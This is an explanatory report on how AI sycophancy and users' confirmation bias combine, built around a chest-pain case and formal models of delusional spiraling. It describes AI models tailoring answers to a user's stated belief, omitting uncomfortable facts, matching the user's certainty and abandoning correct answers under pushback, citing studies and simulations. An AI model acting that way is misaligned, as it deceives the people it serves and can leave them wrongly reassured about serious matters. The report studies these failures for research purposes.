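# Sycophantic AI and confirmation-biased readers: how the two biases combine and how to measure the result

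## The two biases and where each one acts

Sycophancy in an AI model is the tendency to fit answers to the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or balance. Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to seek, accept and give more weight to information that fits an existing belief. Psychologists have studied confirmation bias in the laboratory since around 1960, while research on sycophancy in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is only a few years old. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, both biases act on the same facts. Their effects might multiply, add up or partly cancel, and finding out which requires knowing where in the exchange each one acts.

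Suppose a 58-year-old man has had a burning tightness in his chest for three weeks. He thinks it is acid reflux, but it is angina, pain from a heart muscle that gets too little blood. Four facts count against reflux: the pain comes when he climbs stairs, not after meals; it fades within minutes when he rests; antacid tablets have not helped; and he smokes, which at his age makes heart disease likely enough that a doctor would want to rule it out. He asks a chatbot about the pain.

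Reflux is the man's initial leaning, the answer a person favours before receiving advice. The four points are disconfirming information, meaning any fact, argument or verdict that counts against that leaning. Four steps lead from his suspicion to its consequences: the man words a question, the model selects what goes into the answer, the man reads the answer, and he then acts or asks something else. Confirmation bias can enter at any of the man's three steps, and sycophancy enters when the model selects what goes into the answer.

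### The question

He might type "What causes burning in the chest on the stairs?" or "Which antacid is strongest for reflux?" In the second question, he assumes he has reflux and doesn't mention that the burning happens on the stairs.

Real users often write the second kind. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 health conversations with chatbots and found leading questions, such as whether a particular drug will work for the user's condition, in about 23% of the messages that asked about treatment. Leading questions do no harm if the user's idea is sound, so two clinicians checked the treatments named in 75 of them. Both judged the treatment inappropriate in 18 cases, or 24%. This is a cautious figure, since one clinician flagged 26 cases and the other 28.

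Most people who slant a question do not mean to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and then to write a search term for it. The healthier people believed the item was, the more their search terms leaned towards benefits (a correlation of 0.34), yet only 8% said they had wanted to confirm what they believed. Many people also ask neutral questions, and the correlations were weaker, between 0.13 and 0.24, on topics the researchers picked, such as gas prices and crime rates.

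*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) offers an explanation of confirmation bias that doesn't depend on people wanting to be right. People follow a positive test strategy, which means they test a hypothesis by looking at cases that should fit it. The standard demonstration is a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants learn that the numbers 2-4-6 obey a hidden rule, then propose other triples and hear whether each one obeys it too. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" tries 6-8-10 and similar triples, hears yes each time, and grows confident. But the rule is "increasing numbers". Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so only a triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 2-4-7, can show that the guess is wrong.

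Whether positive testing misleads depends on how the guess relates to the truth, so Klayman and Ha did not conclude that the strategy is foolish. If the hidden rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a positive test such as 1-3-5 would have refuted the guess at once, while tests that didn't fit the guess could never have refuted it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) rebuilt Wason's task with a chatbot. They add that positive testing is close to the most informative way to search when the target is rare.

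It misleads the man with the chest pain badly. If he asks whether reflux causes burning behind the breastbone, the truthful answer is yes, and it would be yes whatever was wrong with him. How far an observation should change his belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he starts at odds of 3 to 1 for reflux (75%), and that burning is equally probable with reflux and with angina. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. Now suppose that pain on the stairs but not after meals is eight times as probable with angina as with reflux. The ratio is 1/8, so the odds become 3 to 8 and the probability of reflux drops to about 27%. If he leaves the stairs out of his question, he misses that second update.

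The wording also affects how the model responds. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher for statements than for questions, and higher still with first-person phrasing. So "I think this is my reflux" tends to get more agreement than "Could this be reflux?"

### The answer

An impartial adviser chooses what to say regardless of the user's view. Asked the antacid question, such an adviser would still point out that chest pain on exertion needs a doctor, or ask when the pain comes on. The raise rate is the share of available disconfirming items that the model mentions. If it mentions two of the man's four, the raise rate is 50%.

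Sycophancy can lower that share in several ways. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants for four behaviours: fitting feedback to the user's taste, fitting answers to the user's stated belief, repeating the user's mistakes, and abandoning a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" When asked this, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In the running case, the model would first recommend a heart check, then drop the recommendation when the man replied that he was sure it was his stomach, though he had given no new fact.

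Later lists of sycophantic behaviors, such as the one in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), add two subtler forms. One is omission, where an answer leaves out relevant concerns because they would be uncomfortable to raise. The other is certainty matching, where the answer's confidence follows the user's confidence instead of the evidence. An answer that ranks antacids accurately but doesn't mention a possible heart problem is an example of omission. Omission is the hardest form to catch because every sentence in the answer is true, so a test that only counts false statements won't detect it.

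An answer might flatter the man by praising him for listening to his body and still refer him to a cardiologist. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes this social sycophancy, which need not change the model's judgment, from substantive sycophancy, which does. Flattery alone doesn't change the raise rate, though it may affect how the man takes the rest of the answer. Even the substantive forms seem to have separate mechanisms. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), one set of attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) responded to an opinion the user had stated, and a distinct set responded to bare pushback such as "Are you sure?" Removing one form of sycophancy from a model could well leave the other in place.

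How often a model is sycophantic depends heavily on the question, and also on how someone has set the model up. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used 500 medical questions and found a pooled sycophancy rate of 16.6% for those on epidemiology and risk factors, against 1.8% to 5.5% for the other categories. In *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* (2025), Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues compared standard ChatGPT with a custom version instructed to be more engaging, using the same kind of conversation with an imaginary patient drawn to "quantum therapy". The standard version pointed out that the therapy lacked scientific support, while the custom one echoed the patient's enthusiasm. One conversation with each version is only an illustration, but anyone can make such a custom version without programming.

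Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that "sycophantic" implies motives, which language models lack, and they would call the models "complacent" instead. The definition used here concerns only how answers vary with the user's view, so it holds under either name.

### When agreement is right

Agreement alone is not evidence of sycophancy. If the pain had come after heavy dinners and gone away with a tablet, "this is probably reflux" would have been a good answer. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue to a belief, preference or self-image; the response moves towards that cue; and the move damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting a needed caveat. The bare ranking of antacids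 meets all three. If the man adds that he had a normal cardiac stress test last week, and the model then treats reflux as more likely, the response meets only the first two conditions, because he has supplied evidence.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) draws the same boundary by how much weight a model gives to new information. Models should revise their answers when new information comes in, but a model is factually sycophantic when it gives a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. Training against sycophancy may make models less responsive to all context, including the stress test.

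A single answer cannot show whether the user's stance affected it, so several research groups now compare answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in that stance. If the model warns the man about his heart when he gives no opinion but omits the warning when he says he suspects reflux, the omission is sycophantic. If it omits the warning both times, the model is simply a poor adviser. That is also bad for him, but it needs a different fix.

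### The reading

Even if the answer mentions the stairs, the man still has to take that information in. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) stresses that people mostly build a one-sided case without noticing, sometimes even for hypotheses in which they have no stake. The slanted question was an example of the first form of confirmation bias, biased search. The other three forms concern what people do with information once they have it.

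Confirmation bias can first affect how the man interprets the answer. When he is told that angina often feels like pressure, he may decide that pressure is just what trapped gas feels like. The bias can also affect how he weighs the evidence. He may accept that his symptoms on the stairs point to his heart, but give that less weight than the burning, which points to his stomach. A week later, he may remember the answer as more favourable to reflux than it was. Nickerson describes a mock-jury study by Pennington and Hastie in which participants were more likely to remember statements as part of the trial evidence if the statements fitted their verdict, even when nobody had presented them.

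The uptake rate is the share of mentioned disconfirming items that the reader takes into account. Multiplying it by the raise rate gives the survival rate, the share of all disconfirming items that the model mentions and the reader takes into account. If the answer contains two of the four points and the man takes one of them into account, the survival rate is 50% times 50%, or 25%.

Biased asking and biased reading are easy to confuse because both leave people believing what they believed before. Leung and Urminsky separated them by having some participants search with their own term about caffeine and others with a balanced one. Prior beliefs predicted later beliefs in both groups, with a slope of 0.64 for people's own terms and 0.55 for the balanced term, so the slanted queries accounted for part of the persistence. The rest does not prove biased reading, because even a fair reader keeps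 some of a prior belief after one search.

### The decision

Finally the man calls a doctor, buys antacids, or types another question. The slant of his first question can influence that choice. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned Dutch students to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and 52% of the benefits group then chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of the risks group.

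Automation bias means following automated advice despite good reasons to doubt it. Selective adherence, a term from research on how public officials use algorithms, means following advice when it matches one's prior belief or stereotype and setting it aside when it does not. If the model agrees with the man that he has reflux, both tendencies lead him to keep that belief, and nobody could tell which one was responsible. If it disagrees, automation bias pushes him towards the model's answer and selective adherence pushes him back towards his own. A sycophantic model seldom disagrees, so he rarely faces the one situation in which deferring to it might have corrected his mistake.

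Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested nearly this situation. Their 81 lay participants read descriptions of symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted their pick, and chose again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of trials where it confirmed their pick. Confidence rose by 0.96 points after confirmation and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. The researchers interpreted the switching as a sign of automation bias and the uneven changes in confidence as a sign of confirmation bias, since deference alone should raise and lower confidence by about the same amount.

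The switching result is hard to dispute, but the confidence result is weaker than it looks because the average after contradiction mixes two groups. Confidence fell by 0.36 points among people who kept their diagnosis and rose by 0.24 among those who switched, but the switchers were rating a different diagnosis the second time. They had presumably lost the most confidence in their first diagnosis, and their second ratings don't measure that loss. An unbiased reader could therefore produce some of the same pattern.

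The experiment also did not show whether the advice helped, because the researchers did not designate a correct diagnosis. Measuring that requires the correction rate, which is the share of initially wrong people who end up right after advice, and the damage rate, which is the share of initially right people who end up wrong. It also requires a control group that decides without consulting the model, since some people in the man's position would have thought of their heart anyway.

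### Why the pair has to be studied together

Batista and Griffiths point out that a language model generates content on demand, so the user's hypothesis can shape the evidence itself. A search engine filters existing pages, and even a slanted query usually returns some dissent. Germani and Spitale describe a loop that may follow, in which the user's belief shapes the prompt, the agreeable answer strengthens the belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next prompt. Their argument is conceptual and has no data, but the first link has some support. Leung and Urminsky showed people ChatGPT answers to opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The model was an old one, GPT-3.5, and it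 may have simply answered the question it received, without being sycophantic.

A test of models alone has to use invented user prompts, and a test of readers alone has to hold the advice constant. Multiplying their results gives the wrong survival rate whenever the people who read most selectively also ask the most slanted questions. Suppose half of all users are open-minded, with a raise rate and an uptake rate of 80% each, and half are committed, with rates of 20% each. A test of models on prompts from both groups finds an average raise rate of 50%. A test of readers who all receive the same advice finds an average uptake rate of 50%. Multiplying these averages gives 25%, but the true average survival rate is 34%. The two groups also differ widely, with 64% of objections reaching the decisions of open-minded users and 4% reaching those of committed users.

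## Theory: an agreeing adviser and a rational reader

Suppose the man with the chest pain has no confirmation bias. He gives every fact its proper likelihood ratio and does not care whether he turns out to be right. A sycophantic adviser can still mislead him. Formal models show how, because they can leave out the reader's bias. How badly he is misled depends mostly on whether he knows how the adviser chooses what to tell him.

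### Yes men

Economists studied sycophancy in people first. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a boss who wants a worker to find something out but can judge the worker's report only by her own opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the logic. The boss has a rough estimate of some number, and the worker can get a better one by working hard. She cannot see the effort or check the true number, so she pays more the closer the report comes to her own estimate. This rewards honest work, since accurate reports tend to land near her estimate, but it also rewards guessing what she thinks and shading the report towards it. A worker who knew her estimate exactly would do best to copy it, and she would learn nothing from the report.

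Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to keep their workers honest by dropping incentive pay. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, so conformity comes from a crude reward and is not inevitable.

User ratings are a crude reward of this kind. Batista and Griffiths list them among the likely causes of sycophancy, because users rate agreement more highly and training on those ratings makes models agree more. Chatbot users also often make the problem worse by putting their opinion in the question. As Overcoming Bias points out, Prendergast's boss should hide hers until the report is in.

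### Evidence drawn from the reader's own guess

Prendergast explains why an adviser would agree. Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a sampling problem to work out how that agreement affects a rational reader. Their reader assigns a probability to each hypothesis and guesses one at random in proportion to those probabilities. An impartial adviser ignores the guess and reports an observation from the real world. A sycophantic adviser produces an observation that would be typical if the guess were true. The reader doesn't know this, so he updates by Bayes' rule as if the observation were independent evidence.

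Suppose the man is again 75% sure he has reflux, and he asks the chatbot what people with his complaint usually report. The earlier invented ratio for pain on the stairs still applies, so 80% of angina patients have it and 10% of reflux patients do. If the chatbot describes a patient with that pain, his belief in reflux drops to 27%, as before. If it describes a patient without it, his belief rises to 93%.

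When he names reflux, the sycophantic chatbot describes a typical reflux patient, so it mentions pain on the stairs only 10% of the time. His belief in reflux then averages 86.5%. When he names angina, the chatbot mentions this pain 80% of the time, and his belief in reflux averages 40.4%. He names reflux three times in four, so his overall average is 0.75 × 86.5% + 0.25 × 40.4% = 75%, the same as his starting belief. An impartial adviser would describe what patients with angina, his actual condition, experience, so his belief in reflux would average 40.4% whichever condition he named.

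To prove the general case, let p(h) be the reader's probability for hypothesis h, and let m(d) be his probability of hearing observation d, averaged over all his hypotheses.

- After hearing d, his new probability for h is p(d | h) × p(h) / m(d).
- The adviser draws d from a hypothesis that the reader himself drew from p, so d turns up with probability m(d).
- Multiplying the two cancels m(d) and leaves p(d | h) × p(h). Summed over every possible d, this is p(h).

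The adviser is in effect sampling from the reader's own predictions, so each answer comes up as often as the reader expects. The reader's expected posterior therefore equals the prior.

The average belief in reflux stays at 75%, but each man's belief changes. After one answer, the man's belief is either 27% or 93%. As long as the answers distinguish between the hypotheses, each new one shifts his belief, which can settle only at certainty for or against reflux. If every man like him ends up certain and the average is still 75%, then three quarters of them end up certain of reflux and one quarter certain of angina. In general, the chance of ending in a false belief equals the prior weight on false beliefs. With an impartial adviser, practically all of them would end up certain of angina.

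All of this can happen to an unbiased reader whose only error is to think that the observations come from the world. Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment, and its results fit the theory. People who used an ordinary chatbot grew more confident but rarely found the right answer.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the reader names hypotheses in proportion to his beliefs, so a man who is 75% sure of reflux still asks about angina a quarter of the time. If he always asked about the likelier hypothesis, his belief in reflux would rise to an average of 86.5% after the first answer. That increase helps him if he has reflux, but leaves him worse off than the theorem implies if he doesn't.

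### A simulated conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model to explain why some people come out of long chatbot conversations dangerously sure of outlandish things. A user is unsure about one yes-or-no matter, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks it over with a bot. Each round has four steps:

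1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports on one of them. With probability π it responds sycophantically, making whichever claim will most strengthen her belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly.
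4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The bot does not know the truth and has no conclusion to push. It only backs whatever she said last.

The user starts at 50%, and a conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which she became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

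A naive user, who takes the bot to be impartial, multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 3/2 for each fact that supports it and by 2/3 for each fact that supports the truth. To reach the 99% threshold, she must hear twelve more facts for the falsehood than for the truth. With an impartial bot, the probability that this ever happens is (2/3) to the power of 12, or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

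The rate climbs with π when the bot is sycophantic. It is significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1 and reaches one half at π = 1. Beliefs also polarise, with some users quickly becoming sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues added a bot that makes random claims regardless of what the user thinks, to separate sycophancy from unreliability. This bot also misled users, but significantly less often than the sycophantic bot at every π above zero.

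Real chatbots' position on this scale is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate from *SycEval* (2025), a test of several leading models. But that estimate includes harmless changes of answer. Batista and Griffiths report that models in the same study were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

The one-half at π = 1 matches the sampling argument's prediction for a user who starts with half her belief on the falsehood. The match depends on that even start, because the adviser in the sampling argument produces typical data, some of which count against the guess, while a fully sycophantic bot in the simulation backs the guess every time. The simulation's likelihoods imply that a user who starts at 60% for the falsehood would end up sure of it about 74% of the time, and one who starts at 77% about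 97% of the time, though Chandra and colleagues do not report these figures. An adviser that always agrees therefore amplifies a wrong leaning, even in a reader who weighs each claim correctly given her own beliefs.

A later model suggests that mild sycophancy might do no harm. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, track a person's log-odds H over time. In their balanced case, H changes at the rate aH − 2r sinh H, where a is the strength of the feedback and r is the strength of the person's own pull back to the undecided middle. Belief returns to the middle if a is below 2r, but if a is above 2r, the middle becomes unstable and belief moves to one of two self-sustaining extremes. Chandra and colleagues found no such safe level of sycophancy, because the user in their model never forgets and nothing pulls her back. Neither group fitted its model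 to data, so we don't know which describes people better. Ghosh and colleagues also define a as the bot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's love of flattery. The two biases therefore multiply by assumption, so the model cannot be evidence that they do.

### True facts, chosen to agree

To see whether stopping the bot from making things up would help, Chandra and colleagues tested a factual sycophant, which reports only true facts but picks the one that best supports what the user has just said. Naive users spiralled less often than with the fabricating bot, but the rate still rose with π, and at π = 0.1 it was again significantly above the baseline.

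When the user voices the falsehood, a fully sycophantic factual bot mentions a fact that supports her unless both facts it has drawn point to the truth. She therefore hears a fact on the side of the truth in 36% of those rounds, compared with 60% from an impartial bot. The sycophantic bot mentions 30% of the disconfirming facts it has drawn (its raise rate) instead of 50%.

The bot often has nothing agreeable to report when it has only two facts to choose from, but with more facts it nearly always has something. The table gives the chance that a naive user who starts at 50% ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, if the conversation has no time limit and the sycophantic bots have π = 1. These figures are calculated from the model's rules, not taken from the paper's simulations.

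| Bot | Chance of a spiral |
|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.8% |
| Factual sycophant, two facts per round | 15% |
| Factual sycophant, five facts per round | 40% |
| Fabricating sycophant | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues write that their qualitative results do not depend strongly on the parameters. That seems true of whether the effect exists, but how much factuality helps depends heavily on how many facts the bot can choose from. Most medical or political questions offer far more than five, so a bot that checks every claim against a source could mislead a trusting reader on them almost as often as one that invents its claims.

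### Readers who suspect the adviser

The readers so far have trusted the bot completely. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how the bot works but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each answer she jointly updates her beliefs about π and the matter itself.

Knowing the bot's selection rule helps her a great deal. If she were certain that she faced a factual sycophant with π = 1 and two facts per round, agreement would multiply her odds by only about 1.3 instead of 1.5, because the bot can usually find a fact that agrees with her. Contradiction would shift her odds the other way by a factor of 2.25, because it means that both facts went against her. On average she would even learn slightly faster than from an impartial bot, which looks at only one fact. In this model, selecting facts therefore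 harms a reader only if she does not know exactly how the bot selects them.

The simulated informed user is in between, and she does much better than the naive one. The axis for spiral rates is marked up to 60% in the chart for naive users and 1.5% in the chart for informed users. Sycophancy still has a measurable effect. With the fabricating bot, the rate is significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declines from 0.6 onwards because the user can detect that a bot that agrees so often is sycophantic. With the factual bot, the rate rises with π, is significantly above the baseline from 0.2, and is higher than with the fabricating bot. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions.

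When the fabricating bot is highly sycophantic, the informed user usually works that out and discounts its answers. She stays near 50%, avoiding the false belief but learning little. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) helps explain this. It shows, roughly, that if two rational people start from different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to his own view. A doctor who is sure the man has angina should therefore expect good evidence to move the man's belief towards angina. Fabrication makes the bot's answers less informative, so the doctor should expect them to correct the man's belief less.

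Chandra and colleagues conclude that even an informed, ideally rational user remains vulnerable, but there is a limit on how vulnerable she can be. The following derivation of that limit is new to this report. It assumes that her model of the bot is correct and averages over her prior on π, as if each user met a bot whose π was drawn at random from that prior.

Let L be her odds on the falsehood, meaning her probability for the falsehood divided by her probability for the truth. She starts at 50%, so L = 1, and 99% certainty in the falsehood corresponds to L = 99.

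- Before each answer, she can work out how probable it would be if the falsehood held (call this a) and if the truth held (call this b). Both figures average over what she would believe about π in each case.
- When the answer arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies L by a/b. Her own message does not affect the ratio, because she picks it from beliefs she already has.
- Since her model is correct, the answer arrives with probability b. The expected multiplier is the sum of b × a/b over all possible answers, which is the sum of the a's. Probabilities add up to 1, so on average L neither grows nor shrinks.

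A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. With c = 99, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1/99, or about 1.01%.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the same two steps for the odds between two statistical hypotheses. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves a version that averages over a prior, which is needed when π is unknown. Statisticians value the inequality because it holds however often they check the data. For example, *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) uses it to let experimenters check their results after every observation without raising the false alarm rate. Similarly, neither a longer conversation nor a bot with more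 facts to choose from raises the user's cap.

The effect on informed users is therefore small. A user who rightly trusts an impartial bot has a 0.8% chance of a spiral through bad luck alone. An informed user's chance is at most 1.01% on average, so the difference is at most about a quarter of a percentage point. The rate at a particular π can exceed 1.01% if the rates at other values are lower, which is consistent with an axis marked up to 1.5%. With 10,000 runs per setting, a rate near 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so even a small difference can be statistically significant.

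Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates matter at scale, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point, but in the same model an impartial bot would leave almost eight million out of a billion users sure of something false. The relevant figure for policy is how many more users a sycophantic bot would leave in that position.

The cap fails if the user's model of the bot is wrong. In the extreme case, a naive user gives all her prior weight to π = 0, and her chance of a spiral can reach one half. A milder mistake would be to expect mostly impartial bots when most bots in use are moderately sycophantic. So "even in ideal Bayesians" covers two different results. The effect is large for rational readers with a false belief about their source, and small for those whose suspicions are roughly correct.

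Real users may fall outside both groups. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiralling. So many people use chatbots that two cases cannot refute a 1% cap. But the same paper cites studies in which some people noticed the sycophancy and welcomed it, which no rational reader in these models does. The cap also does not apply to readers who misread the evidence.

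### The prosecutor and the judge

An adviser can mislead even someone who knows exactly what the adviser is doing. Chandra and colleagues explain this by comparison with a result from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In that paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its outcome honestly.

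With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Anyone it incriminates is guilty with probability exactly 50%, so the judge convicts, and the conviction rate is 60%. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly. Her estimated probability of guilt still averages 30%, since it is 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40. Bayes' rule fixes only that average, so the prosecutor can design the investigation to bring as many defendants as possible up to her threshold for conviction.

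A sycophantic bot likewise changes the distribution of beliefs for a reader who knows it is sycophantic, and more of those beliefs may cross a threshold. The comparison is loose, though, because the prosecutor wants one particular verdict and designs the best possible way to get it, while the bot agrees with whatever the user said last. The prosecutor also cannot conceal what he finds, whereas a factual sycophant works by leaving facts out.

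The judge wrongly convicts 43% of innocent defendants, while the informed user becomes wrongly certain at most about 1% of the time. Most of the gap comes from their different thresholds. In general, the argument behind the 1/99 bound caps the error rate at the starting odds on the falsehood divided by the odds at which the person acts. The judge starts at odds of 3 to 7 on guilt and convicts at even odds, so the cap is 3/7, which the prosecutor reaches exactly. The simulated user starts at even odds and has to reach 99 to 1, so the cap is 1/99.

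Few everyday decisions need 99% certainty. Suppose the man would skip the doctor once he was 80% sure he had reflux, which is odds of 4 to 1. If he started at even odds, the upper limit on his chance of being wrongly reassured would be 25%, even if he understood perfectly how the chatbot works. He actually started at 3 to 1, which raises the limit to 75%.

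## Theory: an agreeing adviser and a biased reader

The 75% limit assumes that the man reads every answer correctly. If he has confirmation bias, he may mistake an objection for support, and then the limit no longer applies. Rabin and Schrag modelled this kind of reader in *First Impressions Matter* (1999).

### A reader who misreads objections

The reader in this model starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a long series of independent signals. Each signal points to the truth with probability θ, which is between 1/2 and 1. He updates by Bayes' rule. His only mistake is that when a signal goes against the hypothesis he currently thinks more likely, he unknowingly misreads it as support with probability q.

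Suppose the man has come to favour reflux although he has angina, and θ is 0.6. Then 40% of the signals support reflux, and he misreads a share q of the other 60% as supporting it too. In total, (1 − θ) + qθ of the signals seem to him to support reflux. If q is 10%, the total is 46%, and his belief still drifts towards angina. It drifts towards reflux instead once the total exceeds one half, which happens when q exceeds 1 − 1/(2θ), or one sixth here.

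Above that point, further evidence tends to make him surer of the wrong diagnosis. Rabin and Schrag proved that he may never recover, even after infinitely many signals. If he starts undecided and misreads a quarter of the contrary signals, he has an 18% chance of ending up certain of the wrong diagnosis. If he misreads half, the chance is 34%.

Weak evidence makes this much worse. If θ is 0.551, a reader who starts 60% sure of the falsehood and misreads a third of the contrary signals has almost an 80% chance of never giving it up. A reader who misreads signals at the same rate eventually gives up the falsehood if θ is 0.9.

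Rabin and Schrag argue that readers grow surer of their existing beliefs, whereas people who merely stopped paying attention would keep theirs without growing surer. Their evidence includes a 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross, in which seventy undergraduates saw a nine-year-old girl in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Half of each group then rated her reading, placing her at an average grade level of 4.29 if they had seen the well-off neighbourhood and 3.90 if they had seen the poor one. The other half first watched the same recording of her answering questions with mixed success, and their averages were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

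### Adding an agreeing chatbot

Now suppose that every signal reaches the man through a chatbot. With probability π, the sycophancy rate from the simulated conversations, the chatbot agrees with him instead of passing on the true signal. It passes on a true signal against reflux with probability 1 − π, and he reads that signal correctly with probability 1 − q, so he perceives contrary signals at the rate θ(1 − π)(1 − q). His belief drifts towards the truth only while this rate exceeds one half.

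Rabin and Schrag's model has no chatbot, so the figures below are illustrations rather than findings. They assume that the two filters are independent, so the man is equally likely to misread any objection the chatbot passes on. The drift calculation also assumes that he keeps believing it is reflux and that θ is 0.6.

| Bias | Signals he perceives as contrary | Net drift per 100 signals |
|---|---|---|
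| Neither | 60% | 20 towards the truth |
| 10% in the chatbot or in the man | 54% | 8 towards the truth |
| 10% in each | 48.6% | 2.8 towards the falsehood |

A man with a 10% bias who uses a chatbot with a 10% bias is in the same position as a man with no chatbot who misreads 19% of objections. Putting 19% into Rabin and Schrag's formula gives his long-run risk of ending up certain of reflux, if his belief can change and the chatbot agrees with whichever diagnosis he currently favours. The risk is 6.5% if he starts undecided and about 21% if he starts 77% sure of reflux. With only one of the two biases, it is zero in both cases.

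The two biases' effects on the drift overlap slightly rather than amplify each other. Each bias alone reduces the drift by 12 signals per 100, but together they reduce it by 22.8 instead of 24, because the man cannot misread an objection that the chatbot has already replaced. The lasting error appears because their combined effect crosses a threshold that neither reaches alone.

The threshold also matters less in a short conversation. Over 20 answers, adding the second bias shifts the expected balance by about two signals, while the standard deviation from chance alone is about 4.5. Stronger evidence raises the threshold. Equal biases of about 9% are enough to reverse the drift when θ is 0.6, but they have to reach about 25% when θ is 0.9.

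Rabin and Schrag note that a reader who overlooks objections, instead of misreading them, would give the same qualitative results. However, misreading an objection removes evidence for the truth and adds evidence for the falsehood, while overlooking it only removes evidence for the truth. If both the chatbot and the man only drop objections, the combined rate needed to reverse the drift is therefore exactly twice as high, or one third when θ is 0.6. Biases of 10% on each side then fall well short, but 20% on each side is enough.

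### Leaving facts out

Most sycophantic answers probably omit facts more often than they invent them, so a second example uses omission alone. Suppose there are 10 facts for reflux and 20 against it, all equally strong. An impartial model mentions 32.5% of each kind, while a sycophantic one mentions 40% of the supporting facts and 25% of the opposing ones. An unbiased reader gives every fact he sees a weight of 0.65. A biased reader gives supporting facts a weight of 0.8 and opposing facts 0.5.

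Each side's support in the reader's decision is the number of facts on that side, times the share the adviser mentions, times the weight the reader gives them. With both biases, for example, the supporting side gets 10 × 0.40 × 0.8 = 3.2 and the opposing side gets 20 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5.

| Bias | Support for reflux | Opposition to reflux | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.1 | 4.2 | −2.1 |
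| Sycophantic model only | 2.6 | 3.25 | −0.65 |
| Biased reader only | 2.6 | 3.25 | −0.65 |
| Both | 3.2 | 2.5 | +0.7 |

With either bias alone, the man still ends up with more evidence against reflux than for it. With both, he ends up with more evidence for reflux, even though every statement he read was true and most of the facts suggested a heart problem.

The example again assumes that the filters are independent and that his belief stays fixed while he reads, and all its rates are invented. Real rates may be milder. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents evidence that it says should ease worries about confirmatory feedback from AI.

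### What "compounding" can mean

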